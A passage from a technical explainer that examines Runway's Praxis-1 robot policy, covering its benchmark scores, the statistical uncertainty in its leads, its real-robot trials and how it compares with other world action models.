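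The test is partly familiar to a policy trained on DROID. About 69% of the words for the benchmark's objects also occur in DROID, and the simulated cameras sit roughly where DROID's real ones did. Camera positions matter a lot. On two easy tasks, Yang and colleagues found that the VLA π0.5 succeeded 85% of the time when they moved the outside camera but only 60% when they moved the wrist camera. A high score on RoboLab-120 therefore shows that a policy can handle new scenes and tasks on a familiar robot, but not that it can handle a new robot.

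### How the simulator judges a task

One of the tasks is "Put all plastic bottles away in the bin". The robot has to recognise the bottles among the other objects, pick them up one after another and drop each into the bin. NVlabs' *RoboLab*, the benchmark's public code, then checks whether the robot succeeded by combining simple conditions, such as whether a particular object is inside a particular container.

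This makes the scoring consistent, but it can be too generous. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* describes an attempt in which a policy put all the bottles in the recycling bin and then added an orange. The policy had technically done the task, but someone would have to take the orange out.

The success rate also doesn't count partial progress. A robot that picks up the right bottle but drops it just short of the bin gets the same score as one that never moves. RoboLab can therefore award partial credit for stages such as grasping an object and holding it over its destination. On the hardest tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 13.5% of attempts but earned 44% of the available credit. The leaderboard lists no partial credit for Praxis-1, so it doesn't show whether the model's 645 failures came close to success.

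Success also depends on how the instruction is worded. Each task has a default instruction, a vague one and a more specific one. In one example on the project site, π0.5 took 8.9 seconds to follow "Take all the bananas out of the bin" and 20.1 seconds to follow "Take the bananas out", and it failed at "Empty the grey bin". Across all 120 tasks, its success rate fell from 28.0% with the default wording to 15.3% with the vague one. The leaderboard ranks π0.5 by the 28.0%, so Praxis-1's 46.2% is presumably also for the default wording. Praxis-1 would probably succeed less often with vague instructions.

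### Where Praxis-1 ranks

The table shows the top of NVIDIA's leaderboard and a few well-known models further down.

| Rank | Model | Type | Parameters | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AMP1 | Agentic language model | not listed | 86.0% |
| 2 | SenseNova-RoboRSI | Agentic language model | not listed | 57.1% |
| 3 | Lakeside | "LWM" | 5 billion | 51.0% |
| 4 | BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 8 billion | 49.2% |
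| 5 | Praxis-1 | WAM | 27.3 billion | 46.2% |
| 6 (tie) | FLUX 3 Action | WAM | 7 billion | 42.9% |
| 6 (tie) | Cosmic | Motion planning with a foundation model | about 0.35 billion | 42.3% |
| 8 | Cosmos3 Nano | WAM | 16 billion | 36.8% |
| 11 (tie) | π0.5 | VLA | 3.3 billion | 28.0% |
| 12 | DreamZero | WAM | 14 billion | 25.7% |

An agentic language model normally looks at the scene, decides what to do next, calls other software to do it and checks the result. AMP1 also receives depth images, which record how far away each point is, while Praxis-1 gets only colour images and the robot's state. AMP1 is therefore a different kind of system with more information. Still, AMP1's 86.0% shows that this arm can do most of the tasks, so impossible tasks can't explain many of Praxis-1's failures.

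Larger models also don't always rank higher. Lakeside and BiMind v0.5 both beat Praxis-1 with less than a third of its parameters. Cosmic, which combines learned models with conventional planning software, scores within four points of Praxis-1 with about one eightieth of its parameters. Like AMP1, Cosmic uses depth images.

Runway calls Praxis-1 the top-performing world action model on the leaderboard and says it outperforms every VLA with open weights. The first claim is correct under NVIDIA's labels. NVIDIA labels Lakeside an "LWM" without spelling out the term on the leaderboard, but the letters probably stand for a kind of world model, in which case Lakeside might also count as a world action model under a broader definition.

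The second claim would be false without the word "open-weight", because BiMind v0.5, a VLA, scored three points higher than Praxis-1. The leaderboard doesn't show which models have open weights, but Spider's Web reports that Runway leads among open models and not in the full ranking, which includes closed systems.

Runway's release post encourages that mistake with a table headed "RoboLab-120 Leaderboard", which lists only four models, with Praxis-1 at the top, followed by FLUX 3 Action, Cosmos3 Nano and π0.5. NVIDIA's leaderboard doesn't date its entries, so some of the systems now above Praxis-1 may have been added after the post was published. The order is unlikely to change soon, because NVIDIA has paused submissions while it revises the process.

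### What the score leaves out

The leaderboard lists about 70 GB of graphics memory for Praxis-1. That is enough for the full 16-bit weights, so Runway probably ran the test without compressing the model. The 46.2% score may not hold for a compressed version.

RoboLab scores may also not reflect slow planning. NVlabs estimates in RoboLab's code documentation that 100 tasks take 30 hours of processor time if each run of the policy takes about 200 milliseconds. If a test takes longer with a slower policy, simulated time probably stops while the policy computes.

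The leaderboard also measures how smoothly the arm moves, using the speed of the gripper, on a scale where numbers closer to zero mean less jerking. Praxis-1 is the smoothest of four models compared here, scoring −4.87 against −5.37 for FLUX 3 Action, −5.99 for Cosmos3 Nano and −8.34 for π0.5. Its gripper averages 6.7 cm a second, a little slower than FLUX 3 Action's 7.4 but faster than π0.5's 5.4. If the simulator waits for the model to finish each plan, though, switching between plans is easier to get right than on a real robot.

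### Where the lead over FLUX 3 Action comes from

Yang and colleagues sort the tasks into simple, moderate and complex with a formula:

difficulty = number of subtasks + weight of the hardest skill

The weight is 0 for recognising an object, 1 for spatial reasoning, 2 for procedures such as stacking, and 3 for turning objects over or handling moving ones. A task with two subtasks that requires stacking gets 2 + 2 = 4. Tasks with totals up to 2 are simple, those with 3 or 4 are moderate, and those with higher totals are complex.

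| Difficulty | Tasks | Praxis-1 | FLUX 3 Action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 64 | 300 of 640 (46.9%) | 314 of 640 (49.1%) | −2.2 points |
| Moderate | 39 | 187 of 390 (47.9%) | 153 of 390 (39.2%) | +8.7 points |
| Complex | 17 | 68 of 170 (40.0%) | 48 of 170 (28.2%) | +11.8 points |
| All | 120 | 555 of 1,200 (46.2%) | 515 of 1,200 (42.9%) | +3.3 points |

FLUX 3 Action does slightly better on simple tasks, and Praxis-1 does better on the others. Praxis-1's success rate falls by only 7 points from simple to complex tasks, while FLUX 3 Action's falls by 21. On complex tasks, Praxis-1 also beats BiMind v0.5, which scored 32.4%.

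This is the most interesting part of Praxis-1's result, because small errors tend to add up over a long task. Runway argues that its models learn from video what a half-finished task looks like. If so, Praxis-1 should have an advantage on long tasks. However, FLUX 3 Action also builds on video, so video pretraining alone doesn't explain why Praxis-1 does better. Praxis-1 is also almost four times as large, and the two companies trained on different data.

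Praxis-1's results are worse on simple tasks. It fails more than half of its attempts, even though many of the tasks involve just one or two steps. If the robot is failing these short tasks because it picks up the wrong object or fumbles the grasp, better planning wouldn't help much.

NVIDIA also groups the tasks by the abilities they need. Relational tasks involve counting, positions, or words such as "and" and "or". Visual tasks depend on recognising an object's colour, size or type. Procedural tasks involve stacking, turning things over or working out how to use an object. One task can belong to several groups, so the group totals add up to more than 1,200.

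| Ability | Praxis-1 | FLUX 3 Action | Cosmos3 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | 207 of 420 (49.3%) | 208 of 420 (49.5%) | 207 of 420 (49.3%) |
| Visual | 322 of 840 (38.3%) | 299 of 840 (35.6%) | 219 of 840 (26.1%) |
| Procedural | 88 of 220 (40.0%) | 79 of 220 (35.9%) | 60 of 220 (27.3%) |

The three models score almost the same on relational tasks. Praxis-1's lead over Cosmos3 Nano comes from tasks that require recognising the right object or handling it in a particular way. Praxis-1 has no visible advantage in following instructions about numbers and positions.

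### Could the lead be luck?

The simplest way to check is to treat every episode as an independent trial. The standard error of the difference between Praxis-1 and FLUX 3 Action is then

√(0.4625 × 0.5375 / 1,200 + 0.4292 × 0.5708 / 1,200) ≈ 0.020

or about 2.0 percentage points. The lead of 3.3 points is 1.6 times as large, just short of the 1.96 that researchers usually require. The 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 7.3 points. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in ten.

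By the same calculation, Praxis-1's 9.5-point lead over Cosmos3 Nano is almost five standard errors and its 18-point lead over π0.5 is more than nine, so neither is due to chance. The three-point gap between Praxis-1 and BiMind v0.5 could be, so Praxis-1's fifth place is about as uncertain as its lead over FLUX 3 Action.

But the episodes are not really independent, because each policy attempts each task 10 times, and one task may be easy for a policy while another is almost impossible. π0.5, for example, succeeded in 65.7% of attempts at tasks that involve counting, but in only 10.0% of attempts at tasks that require working out how to use an object.

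As an extreme case, suppose a policy always succeeds at 55 of the tasks and always fails at the other 65, so it scores 45.8%. If NVIDIA repeated the test on the same tasks, the policy would get exactly the same score, so the standard error would be zero. If NVIDIA instead wrote 120 new tasks of the same kind, each would act as a single pass-or-fail trial, and the standard error would be about 4.5 points. The formula for independent episodes gives 1.4 points, which is too high for the repeated test and too low for the new tasks.

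If the question is only whether Praxis-1 is better than FLUX 3 Action at these 120 tasks, the true standard error is probably below 2.0 points, and the lead looks more solid. But a robot maker is more likely to care about other tasks, and for those the standard error is probably larger.

How much larger depends on how much the gap between the two policies' true success rates varies from task to task. Suppose it typically varies by 30 points (an invented figure). The choice of tasks alone would then contribute 30/√120 ≈ 2.7 points to the standard error. Chance variation within each task would bring the total to about 3 points. The 95% interval would widen to roughly −3 to 9 points, so Praxis-1 would be only somewhat more likely to be the better policy.

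A few tasks could also account for the whole lead. Praxis-1 succeeded in 40 more episodes than FLUX 3 Action, a gap that four tasks would produce if Praxis-1 always completed them and FLUX 3 Action never did. On complex tasks the lead is 20 episodes, which two such tasks would produce.

The advantage on harder tasks is more convincing when the moderate and complex groups are combined. Across those 56 tasks, Praxis-1 succeeded in 45.5% of episodes and FLUX 3 Action in 35.9%. With the same hypothetical 30-point variation, the standard error would be about 4.5 points, and the 9.6-point gap would be about twice that. This is decent evidence, although combining the groups after seeing the results makes it look somewhat stronger than it is.

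Yang and colleagues recommend at least 100 episodes per task to distinguish policies that differ by less than 10 points. That would largely settle which model is better at the existing tasks, but it would do little to show which is better at others. NVIDIA would need to add more tasks to test that.

Because the tasks are public, a developer can also test several versions of a model and submit the one with the highest score. If 10 versions were equally good and their scores varied with a standard error of 1.4 points, the highest score would be about two points too high on average. Any entrant can do this, but a two-point advantage would be more than half of the 3.3-point gap.

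### SimplerEnv and Google's robot

SimplerEnv recreates real robot set-ups in simulation, so developers can test a policy trained on real recordings without having the robot. Runway fine-tuned Praxis-1 for a Google robot. Runway calls the robot RT-1, although that is the name of the policy Google published for it in 2022. Runway reports that Praxis-1 succeeded 80.0% of the time, compared with 52.4% for the original RT-1 policy.

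SimplerEnv has several tasks for this robot. *Update pipeline tag and add paper link*, a revision of the model card for a VLA called SpatialVLA, lists picking up a Coke can, moving one object near another, and opening or closing a drawer. It reports "visual matching" results, for which the simulator imitates the look of the real scene as closely as possible, and "variant aggregation" results, which are averaged over scenes that vary in ways such as lighting and background.

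Runway's release post doesn't identify the tasks or the kind of result behind the 80.0% score. An average that includes a hard drawer task can be far lower than one for picking up cans, so comparing this score with another developer's SimplerEnv score is risky.

Praxis-1's 27.6-point lead over RT-1 is too large to be luck in any test of reasonable size. Even with only 100 episodes per policy, it would be more than four standard errors. But RT-1 is older than every model in the leaderboard table above, so beating it in 2026, even by this much, doesn't show that Praxis-1 is better than current policies. A recent VLA, fine-tuned on the same recordings and tested on the same tasks, would be a much better comparison.

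The 80.0% score is more useful as evidence that Praxis-1 can adapt to a new robot, since Runway says this robot was absent from the training data. RoboLab-120 can't provide that evidence if Praxis-1 had already trained on recordings from a Franka arm. The release post doesn't say how much fine-tuning data Runway used, so we can't tell how easily the model adapted. Google recorded a large collection of demonstrations for RT-1. If Runway used all of it, 80.0% is a respectable score but weak evidence of how well Praxis-1 would work for a company with only half an hour of demonstrations.

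## How well does Praxis-1 work on real robots?

Praxis-1 can do simple tasks on a real robot arm most of the time. There is much less evidence about harder tasks, and the published trials are too few to show that it beats its closest rival or is dependable enough for a factory. The table gives the results of the counted trials, with the range of true success rates consistent with each.

| Trial | Successes | 95% interval |
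|---|---|---|
| Praxis-1, simple tasks on a Franka arm | 88 of 100 | 80–94% |
| FLUX 3 Action, simple tasks on a Franka arm | 80 of 100 | 71–87% |
| Praxis-1, picking up planks one at a time | 15 of 15 | 78–100% |
| Praxis-1, clearing a disordered pile of new planks | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

### Trials on a Franka arm

Spider's Web reports that the comparison with FLUX 3 Action used a Franka FR3, a newer version of the arm that researchers used to record DROID. The tasks were simple, such as moving objects from one place to another.

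An 88% success rate is good for a general-purpose policy but low for paid work. A robot attempting one such task a minute would fail about seven times an hour, and a person would have to pick up any objects it dropped.

The lead over FLUX 3 Action could be luck. If every attempt is independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 100 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 100) ≈ 0.052

or about 5.2 percentage points. The 8-point lead is about 1.6 times as large, and its 95% interval runs from −2 to 18 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 8-point difference, the testers would need about 325 attempts with each model.

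Praxis-1's simulated lead on RoboLab-120 does little to support its physical lead in the Franka trials. The simulated lead was also about 1.6 standard errors, and two such leads are usually better evidence than one. But the Franka trials used simple tasks, and FLUX 3 Action was slightly ahead on RoboLab's simple tasks.

The evidence would be stronger if both models attempted the same 100 starting arrangements and mostly failed on the same ones. If Praxis-1 succeeded on every arrangement that FLUX 3 Action did, plus eight more, equally good models would produce that eight-to-zero split less than 1% of the time. If the two models never failed on the same arrangement, Praxis-1 would have succeeded alone on 20 and FLUX 3 Action alone on 12. Equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 20% of the time.

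Praxis-1 leads FLUX 3 Action by only eight successes, so the scoring matters too. If a cup ends up balanced on the edge of a tray, a scorer who knows which model moved it may be more generous to one model than to the other. Four generous decisions for Praxis-1 and four harsh ones for FLUX 3 Action would create the whole lead.

Spider's Web gives the 88% result alongside Runway's own benchmark scores, so the result probably comes from Runway. A robot maker should treat it as a company's test of its own product until an outside group repeats it. It would also be much less impressive if the test used objects from the training data rather than new ones.

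Positronic Robotics had already run a blind test of FLUX 3 Action on a real arm. According to Le Fil IA's *Black Forest Labs lance FLUX 3 Action* (2026), an AI-written news summary, it succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts, compared with 27 for Cosmos3 Nano and 13 for π0.5. The one-attempt difference between FLUX 3 Action and Cosmos3 Nano is too small to confirm FLUX 3 Action's lead in simulation, although Le Fil IA says it does. Its lead over π0.5 is much clearer, at almost five standard errors.

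Praxis-1 was not yet available for that test, in which FLUX 3 Action scored 93%. Praxis-1's 88% comes from the other trials, where FLUX 3 Action scored only 80%. The two sets of tasks probably differed in difficulty, so the 88% and 93% should not be compared directly.

Success counts also ignore speed. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, presents a real-robot benchmark from Positronic Robotics that also uses a Franka FR3. Arkhangelskiy objects that most real-robot tests count successes within a fixed time limit, make fewer than 25 attempts per condition and almost never give confidence intervals. PhAIL instead measures how the share of completed attempts grows over time:

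F(t) = attempts that succeeded within t seconds / all attempts

Suppose two policies each complete 88% of their attempts within two minutes. One finishes half of its attempts within 15 seconds, while the other takes 70 seconds. Their success rates are the same, but a warehouse operator would much prefer the first.

### Picking up planks at Noble Machines

The Noble Machines trial is closer to a real job, because the company builds its humanoid to move heavy materials. After its half hour of examples, the robot had to pick up wooden planks one at a time and place them in a container. Le Fil Robotique, summarising an article in The Robot Report, says the robot succeeded in all 15 tries, then cleared a disordered pile of planks it had not seen before in 6 of 10 tries. O'Shei attributes the plank results to Runway.

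Fifteen successes in a row are consistent with a robot that drops one plank in five. If its true success rate were 78%, the chance of such a run would be 0.78¹⁵, or about one in 40, which is the usual cut-off for the lower end of a 95% interval.

The 15 of 15 result counts planks and the 6 of 10 result apparently counts whole piles, so the drop may not mean that the robot struggles with unfamiliar planks. Suppose the robot handles any plank correctly 90% of the time, a pile has five planks, and one mistake ends the try. (The pile size and the one-mistake rule are invented for this example.) The robot would then clear 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of piles and have about a one in five chance of picking up 15 single planks in a row. Both results could therefore come from a robot that handles new planks as well as familiar ones.

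If the robot could try again after dropping a plank, four failed piles would be more worrying, because they would suggest that it sometimes got stuck completely, perhaps on planks that lay across each other. Runway could distinguish these cases by reporting how many planks each pile had and how each failed attempt ended.

The half hour of training is impressive only if other policies need longer to learn the same job. A good test would train a VLA on the same examples and give it the same planks. It would also help to know how well Noble Machines' earlier software did, because the company already had humanoids handling boards. A photograph in *Noble Machines exits stealth with Moby humanoid* (Oitzman, 2026) shows one taking a wooden board from a pile in March, six months before Runway announced Praxis-1.

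Le Fil Robotique also points out that the results come from a pilot test with a single partner, not a commercial deployment, and don't include cycle times. Even a robot with a perfect success rate may not be useful if it takes a minute to move a plank that a worker moves in five seconds.

### Standard Bots, Ultra and the demonstration videos

Runway's September announcement includes one clip of Standard Bots' RO1 arm and one of Ultra's packing robot, both running Praxis-1. Neither that announcement nor the November release post gives the number of attempts or successes for either robot.

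The clips show that engineers can get Praxis-1 to control quite different machines, but not how reliably it does so or how much work the engineers had to put in. Runway said in September that partner testing was designed to check safety as well as efficacy. Counting successes alone wouldn't be enough to check safety, because a robot can put a mug on a tray and knock over a glass on the way.

Runway's own videos cover a wider range of tasks. In the September announcement, a robot on a moving base approaches a shelf, takes a book and puts it away. Four other clips show situations that Runway says defeat policies trained on demonstrations alone:

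- picking one target from many nearly identical objects;
- handling tableware that overlaps and hides other pieces;
- handling ice and clear plastic, which give a camera few clues about depth;
- handling cloth, which has no fixed place to grasp.

These tasks are sensible choices. A towel, for example, changes shape whenever the gripper touches it, unlike a rigid mug with its handle in a predictable place. But Runway doesn't show a policy trained only on demonstrations failing at the same tasks, so viewers can't check the comparison.

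Runway's November release post adds five clips with their instructions. One instruction is "Place the white mug upside down on the yellow tray", so the robot has to turn the mug over as well as move it. Another is to pick up the purple comb on the right and put it into a bag.

A video shows that a robot completed a task at least once, but viewers can't work out the success rate from it. If a policy succeeds only 30% of the time, a company that films ten attempts has a 97% chance of getting at least one success to publish (1 − 0.7¹⁰). In *Where autonomy works*, the research group Epoch AI warns that performance on a task that looks solved in a demonstration may be brittle in deployment. Epoch AI also finds that most industrial and household robot tasks have not reached commercial use.

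### Where Praxis-1 struggles

Runway reportedly acknowledges three weaknesses: objects that look alike, ambiguous instructions and tasks with many steps. This comes from Le Fil Robotique's *Runway publie Praxis-1, un modèle d'action du monde à poids ouverts* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an article in Robotics & Automation News. The list is plausible, but the summary isn't fully reliable. It says the partners have shared no figures from pilot tests, although the same site had reported the plank results ten days earlier.

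The simulated results are consistent with the first weakness. On RoboLab-120, Praxis-1 did worse on tasks that required recognising the right object than on tasks about counting or positions. In a warehouse, two boxes may differ only in a printed label, so this weakness could matter more than the simulated score suggests.

Runway used one of the September videos, a clip with many nearly identical objects, to show Praxis-1 handling a case where other policies fail. If similar objects are also one of the model's admitted weaknesses, the clip probably shows something it can do only sometimes.

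Ambiguous instructions are a problem for any policy that doesn't ask questions. If a room has two cups and three cupboards, a person told to "put the cup away" would ask which cup and where. A policy that can only output movements has to choose a cup and a cupboard, and it may choose wrongly with high confidence. The developer can reduce the problem by writing more specific instructions, which is easier in a factory with a fixed list of jobs than in a home.

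The evidence on long tasks is more mixed. On RoboLab-120, Praxis-1's performance dropped less on complex tasks than FLUX 3 Action's did, but it still failed 60% of them. Long tasks may therefore be a strength compared with similar models but still a weakness in practice. According to Le Fil Robotique, Runway is still working on long-term reasoning and autonomous planning.

### Testing policies inside a world model

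Physical trials are slow, so Runway has also tried replacing them with generated video. *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models* (Chen, Eager Leavitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GWM Robotics could predict how well policies work on real robots. It used tasks and results from RoboArena, where researchers at several universities compare policies on real Franka arms.

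The test covered eight VLAs and worked as follows:

1. GWM Robotics received the starting images from a real RoboArena trial.
2. The policy looked at the images and chose its actions.
3. GWM Robotics generated video of what those actions would do, and the policy used the new images to choose its next actions.
4. About ten people watched each finished video and rated how far the robot had got with the task.

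Chen and colleagues then compared each policy's average score with its real one. The resulting correlation of 0.95 is high, but its precision depends on the number of policies (eight), not on the 1,450 simulated runs. The usual method (Fisher's transformation) gives a 95% interval of

tanh(artanh(0.95) ± 1.96 / √(8 − 3)) ≈ 0.74 to 0.99

So the true correlation could be nearly perfect or only fairly strong. The policies also varied a lot in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The graders correctly identified π0.5 as the best and paligemma-binning as the worst, but these two policies are easy to tell apart because they score 28.0% and 3.4% on RoboLab-120.

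Developers more often need to choose between policies of similar quality. For this, Chen and colleagues report a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, they identify the other policies that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, and take the largest difference in real score between it and any of them. They then average these values over all the policies. A result of zero means the simulator ranked all the policies correctly.

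The result was 0.033. This is an average, so individual errors could be larger, although Chen and colleagues say it means that the worst ranking error between any two policies is negligibly small. If scores run from 0 to 1, the eight values add up to about 0.26. A swapped pair counts once for each policy, so the whole total could have come from one swap between two policies 13 points apart. The actual errors were probably smaller, since Chen and colleagues describe several minor swaps between similar policies. Even so, we can't be sure from this result that the simulator would correctly order two policies 8 points apart, like Praxis-1 and FLUX 3 Action in the Franka trials.

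Runway also compares its method, GWM Robotics, with PolaRiS, a system that reconstructs real scenes in 3D. On the policies that both studies tested, the two effectively tied, with correlations of 0.986 for GWM Robotics and 0.98 for PolaRiS. GWM Robotics is more practical because it needs only starting images, while PolaRiS requires someone to scan the scene and set up the objects.

Praxis-1 was not among the eight policies, so these results don't measure its skill. The study also tested rankings rather than absolute success rates, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If three policies succeed 10%, 20% and 30% of the time on real robots, a simulator that gives them 50%, 60% and 70% correlates perfectly with reality but overstates each success rate by 40 percentage points. All the tests used one type of arm at a table, so the results may not apply to a humanoid carrying planks.

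The GWM Robotics simulator could also miss some of Praxis-1's mistakes, because both build on Runway's video pretraining and could share the same errors. For example, if that training taught both models that a cup never slips from a loose grip, Praxis-1 would use loose grips and the simulator would show them working, even though a real cup would fall.

### Independent tests

RoboArena would be a good place to test Praxis-1 properly. As described in *RoboArena* (2025), an evaluator chooses a task, runs two policies on it without knowing which is which, and says which one did better. The project combines many such comparisons into a ranking. It doesn't standardise tasks or rooms. The paper reports that the first version used the same type of robot as DROID at seven academic institutions and collected more than 600 paired comparisons.

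This design avoids several weaknesses of the Franka trials. The evaluators don't work for the company that made the model, they can't favour it, and they use whatever objects and lighting their own labs have. But the design wouldn't test how well Praxis-1 adapts to a new embodiment, because every lab uses the same kind of arm.

The standings reported in June predate Praxis-1. eWeek's *Spirit AI, a Chinese Robotics Startup, Tops Nvidia in Physical AI Ranking* reports that the VLA Spirit v1.6 led with 1,924 points, followed by Cosmos3 Nano with 1,881 and DreamZero with 1,763. On the usual Elo scale, a 43-point lead means winning about 56% of direct comparisons, so the top two were nearly even.

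Even these rankings should be read with some caution. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that some teams that volunteered to evaluate policies for RoboArena often didn't finish their assigned comparisons. The leaderboard now marks policies with few samples, and Spirit's was one of them. Physical testing also takes a lot of resources. The same essay reports that about 60 teams entered a home-robot competition at Meta, and the organisers briefly tested three of them in a real apartment.

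Praxis-1's score on the simulated benchmark RoboLab-120 is some evidence that it would do well on RoboArena, since NVIDIA says that rankings on the two correlate strongly. But a correlation across many policies doesn't show which of two policies with similar scores would do better, for the same reason as in Runway's study.

On 22 November, eleven days after the release, Le Fil Robotique still listed independent evaluations on physical robots as something to watch for. Because the weights are public, any lab with a DROID-style arm and a large enough processor can run one. A blind comparison with FLUX 3 Action, over a few hundred attempts with objects new to both models, would be far more informative than more videos.

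## How does Praxis-1 differ from other world action models?

Praxis-1 differs from its closest rivals more in size than in method. Like Praxis-1, FLUX 3 Action and NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 policies build on large video models and denoise video and actions together. Praxis-1 has 27 billion parameters, compared with 16 billion for the larger Cosmos 3 policy and 7 billion for FLUX 3 Action. It isn't yet clear how much the extra size helps robot makers.

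Developers disagree more about whether a robot needs to generate video while it acts. Some models learn from video in training but don't generate it at run time, which makes them much faster. They perform almost as well on familiar tasks but may do much worse on unfamiliar ones, which are the main reason to want a model like Praxis-1.

### FLUX 3 Action

Black Forest Labs released FLUX 3 Action in September 2026, seven weeks before Praxis-1. The company first trained the base model on video, images and audio, then added actions. It reports that after 3,500 training steps with actions, the model had fully regained its original video quality, which suggests that one network can learn to control a robot without permanently becoming worse at video.

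FLUX 3 Action generates video each time it plans, as Praxis-1 does, so Black Forest Labs worked hard to make this cheap. One common expense is guidance, a way to make a generator follow its instruction more closely. At each denoising step, the program runs the network once with the instruction and once without it, then exaggerates the difference:

v_guided = w·v(with instruction) − (w − 1)·v(without instruction)

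If the network outputs 0.6 with the instruction and 0.5 without it, and w = 3, the guided velocity is 1.8 − 1.0 = 0.8. Running the network both with and without the instruction doubles the computation for every step. Black Forest Labs trained a "guidance-distilled" version that outputs the guided velocity directly, and a "step-distilled" version that also needs fewer denoising steps.

The company measures speed by the real-time factor:

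real-time factor = computing time / duration of the planned movement

On a B200 data-centre processor, the guidance-distilled version has a factor of 0.048, which means it computes for about 0.05 seconds per second of movement. The step-distilled version is faster, with a factor of 0.015, but scores about four points lower on RoboLab-120. Black Forest Labs gives factors of 0.150 for Cosmos 3 Nano and 0.032 for the VLA π0.5.

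Black Forest Labs claims that FLUX 3 Action runs up to 3.95 times faster than Cosmos 3 Nano, the best open model before it. The speedup can be as low as 1.52 times, depending on the processor and the version. The comparison doesn't include Praxis-1, which wasn't public at the time.

The company also says a fast version of FLUX 3 Action is 1.34 to 2.28 times as fast as π0.5. As it acknowledges, this compares computing time per second of movement, not how long the robot waits for a plan. FLUX 3 Action plans 2.13 seconds of movement at a time, and π0.5 plans 1.0 second. On the B200, a robot would therefore wait about 0.032 seconds for a plan from either model (0.015 × 2.13 for the step-distilled version of FLUX 3 Action and 0.032 × 1.0 for π0.5).

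### NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 policies

Cosmos 3 combines two transformers. The first produces text a piece at a time and can reason about a scene. It guides the second, a diffusion transformer that denoises images, video, audio and actions. NVIDIA trained Cosmos 3 on about 767 million images, as well as the videos and action samples mentioned earlier, and offers it in sizes of 4, 16 and 64 billion parameters.

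NVIDIA built the larger robot policy from the 16-billion-parameter Nano model, which had already learned from several kinds of action data. The company added new layers for actions and trained the policy on DROID. According to the technical report, *Cosmos 3* (2026), DROID contains 76,000 recordings, totaling 350 hours across 564 scenes. The policy receives three camera views, the robot's state and a short instruction.

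Along with its actions, the policy can output a video of what the robot's cameras should see next. An engineer could compare this video with the real camera images to tell whether a failure came from a bad prediction or a badly executed movement. NVIDIA says the policy keeps all the abilities of the original model, including reasoning about a scene.

The 16-billion-parameter policy runs on an RTX PRO 6000 workstation card beside the robot and receives the robot's images over a network. The 4-billion-parameter Edge policy runs on a Jetson Thor inside the robot. The timing given earlier implies a real-time factor of about 0.72, which leaves little time to spare.

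Both policies are released under the OpenMDW 1.1 licence, according to NVIDIA's model cards *Cosmos 3* (2026) and *Cosmos3 Edge Policy DROID* (2026). NVIDIA says the licence permits commercial use. It has also released datasets and the recipe for turning the base model into a policy, whereas Runway's release contains weights and code. The additional material makes Cosmos 3 considerably more useful to researchers who want to know why a policy works, but makes little difference to a company that only wants to fine-tune one.

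### Models that make different choices

**DreamZero**, NVIDIA's earlier joint model, uses all 14 billion of its parameters at every step, while Praxis-1 divides its parameters among experts and uses only some of them at a time. DreamZero needed heavy optimisation to reach about seven chunks per second, so the speed of a large joint model depends a good deal on engineering.

**LingBot-VA**, Ant Group's model that alternates video and actions, has about 5 billion parameters. Hugging Face's *LingBot-VA* explains that the model outputs the position and rotation of each gripper, and separate software works out the joint angles. This makes it easier to use the same commands on arms with different joints, although the software still has to find angles each arm can reach.

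With its default LIBERO settings, LingBot-VA plans 16 actions at a time. Each plan takes about 90 model evaluations, with two for each of the 20 video steps, because they use guidance, and one for each of the 50 action steps. However, the model needs only 18 to 24 GB of graphics memory and, like Praxis-1, has an Apache 2.0 licence.

**Fast-WAM** (Yuan, Dong et al., 2026) learns from video but doesn't generate any when it controls a robot. It adds a 1-billion-parameter action network to the 5-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2. In training, the model denoises both future video and actions, but the action network has access only to the current image and the instruction. Because the action network never learns to rely on future video, the model can skip generating it at run time.

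On a consumer graphics card, Fast-WAM takes 190 milliseconds to plan, while a version that generates video first takes 810. Faster planning lets a robot look again sooner. With the example settings in Hugging Face's *FastWAM*, the model predicts 32 actions, but the robot carries out only 10 before making a new plan.

**Flex-π** (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a 6-billion-parameter model that tries to make up for the limited depth information in ordinary video. It was trained to predict three things about the future: colour video, a 3D map that gives the position of each visible point, and features that help identify objects. Existing software derives the maps and features from the colour images, so the robot needs no depth camera.

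During training, the program hides each kind of input half the time, but the model still has to predict all three. For example, it might have to predict a 3D map from colour images alone. The same saved model can therefore work with whatever inputs are available and generate only the outputs the user wants. It takes about 60 milliseconds to plan actions alone and about 193 milliseconds to generate everything.

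The user picks the mode with a setting that is easy to get wrong. According to the model card, flex-pi's *Flex-π · LIBERO*, the wrong setting produces a plausible but meaningless score with no error message.

The table compares these models, with π0.5 included as a VLA.

| Model | Parameters | Backbone | Generates video while acting? | Reported speed | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praxis-1 | 27 billion | Runway's video pretraining | Yes | None in the release post | Apache 2.0 |
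| FLUX 3 Action | 7 billion | FLUX 3 | Yes | 0.048 s per second of movement (B200) | Open weights |
| Cosmos 3 Nano policy | 16 billion | Cosmos 3 Nano | Yes | 0.150 s per second of movement (B200) | OpenMDW 1.1 |
| Cosmos 3 Edge policy | 4 billion | Cosmos 3 Edge | Yes | 0.72 s per second of movement (Jetson Thor) | OpenMDW 1.1 |
| DreamZero | 14 billion | Wan | Yes | About 0.14 s per plan | Open weights |
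| LingBot-VA | 5 billion | Wan 2.2 | Yes, before each set of actions | About 70 denoising steps per plan | Apache 2.0 |
| Fast-WAM | 6 billion | Wan 2.2 | No | 0.19 s per plan (RTX 5090D) | Open weights |
| Flex-π | 6 billion | Wan 2.2 | Optional | 0.06 to 0.19 s per plan | MIT |
| π0.5 | 3.3 billion | Vision-language model | No | 0.032 s per second of movement (B200) | Open weights |

The speeds come from different processors and cover different lengths of movement, so only the three B200 figures are directly comparable. "Open weights" means anyone can download the model, but a company should read the licence before selling a product built on the model.

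### Does a robot need to generate video while it acts?

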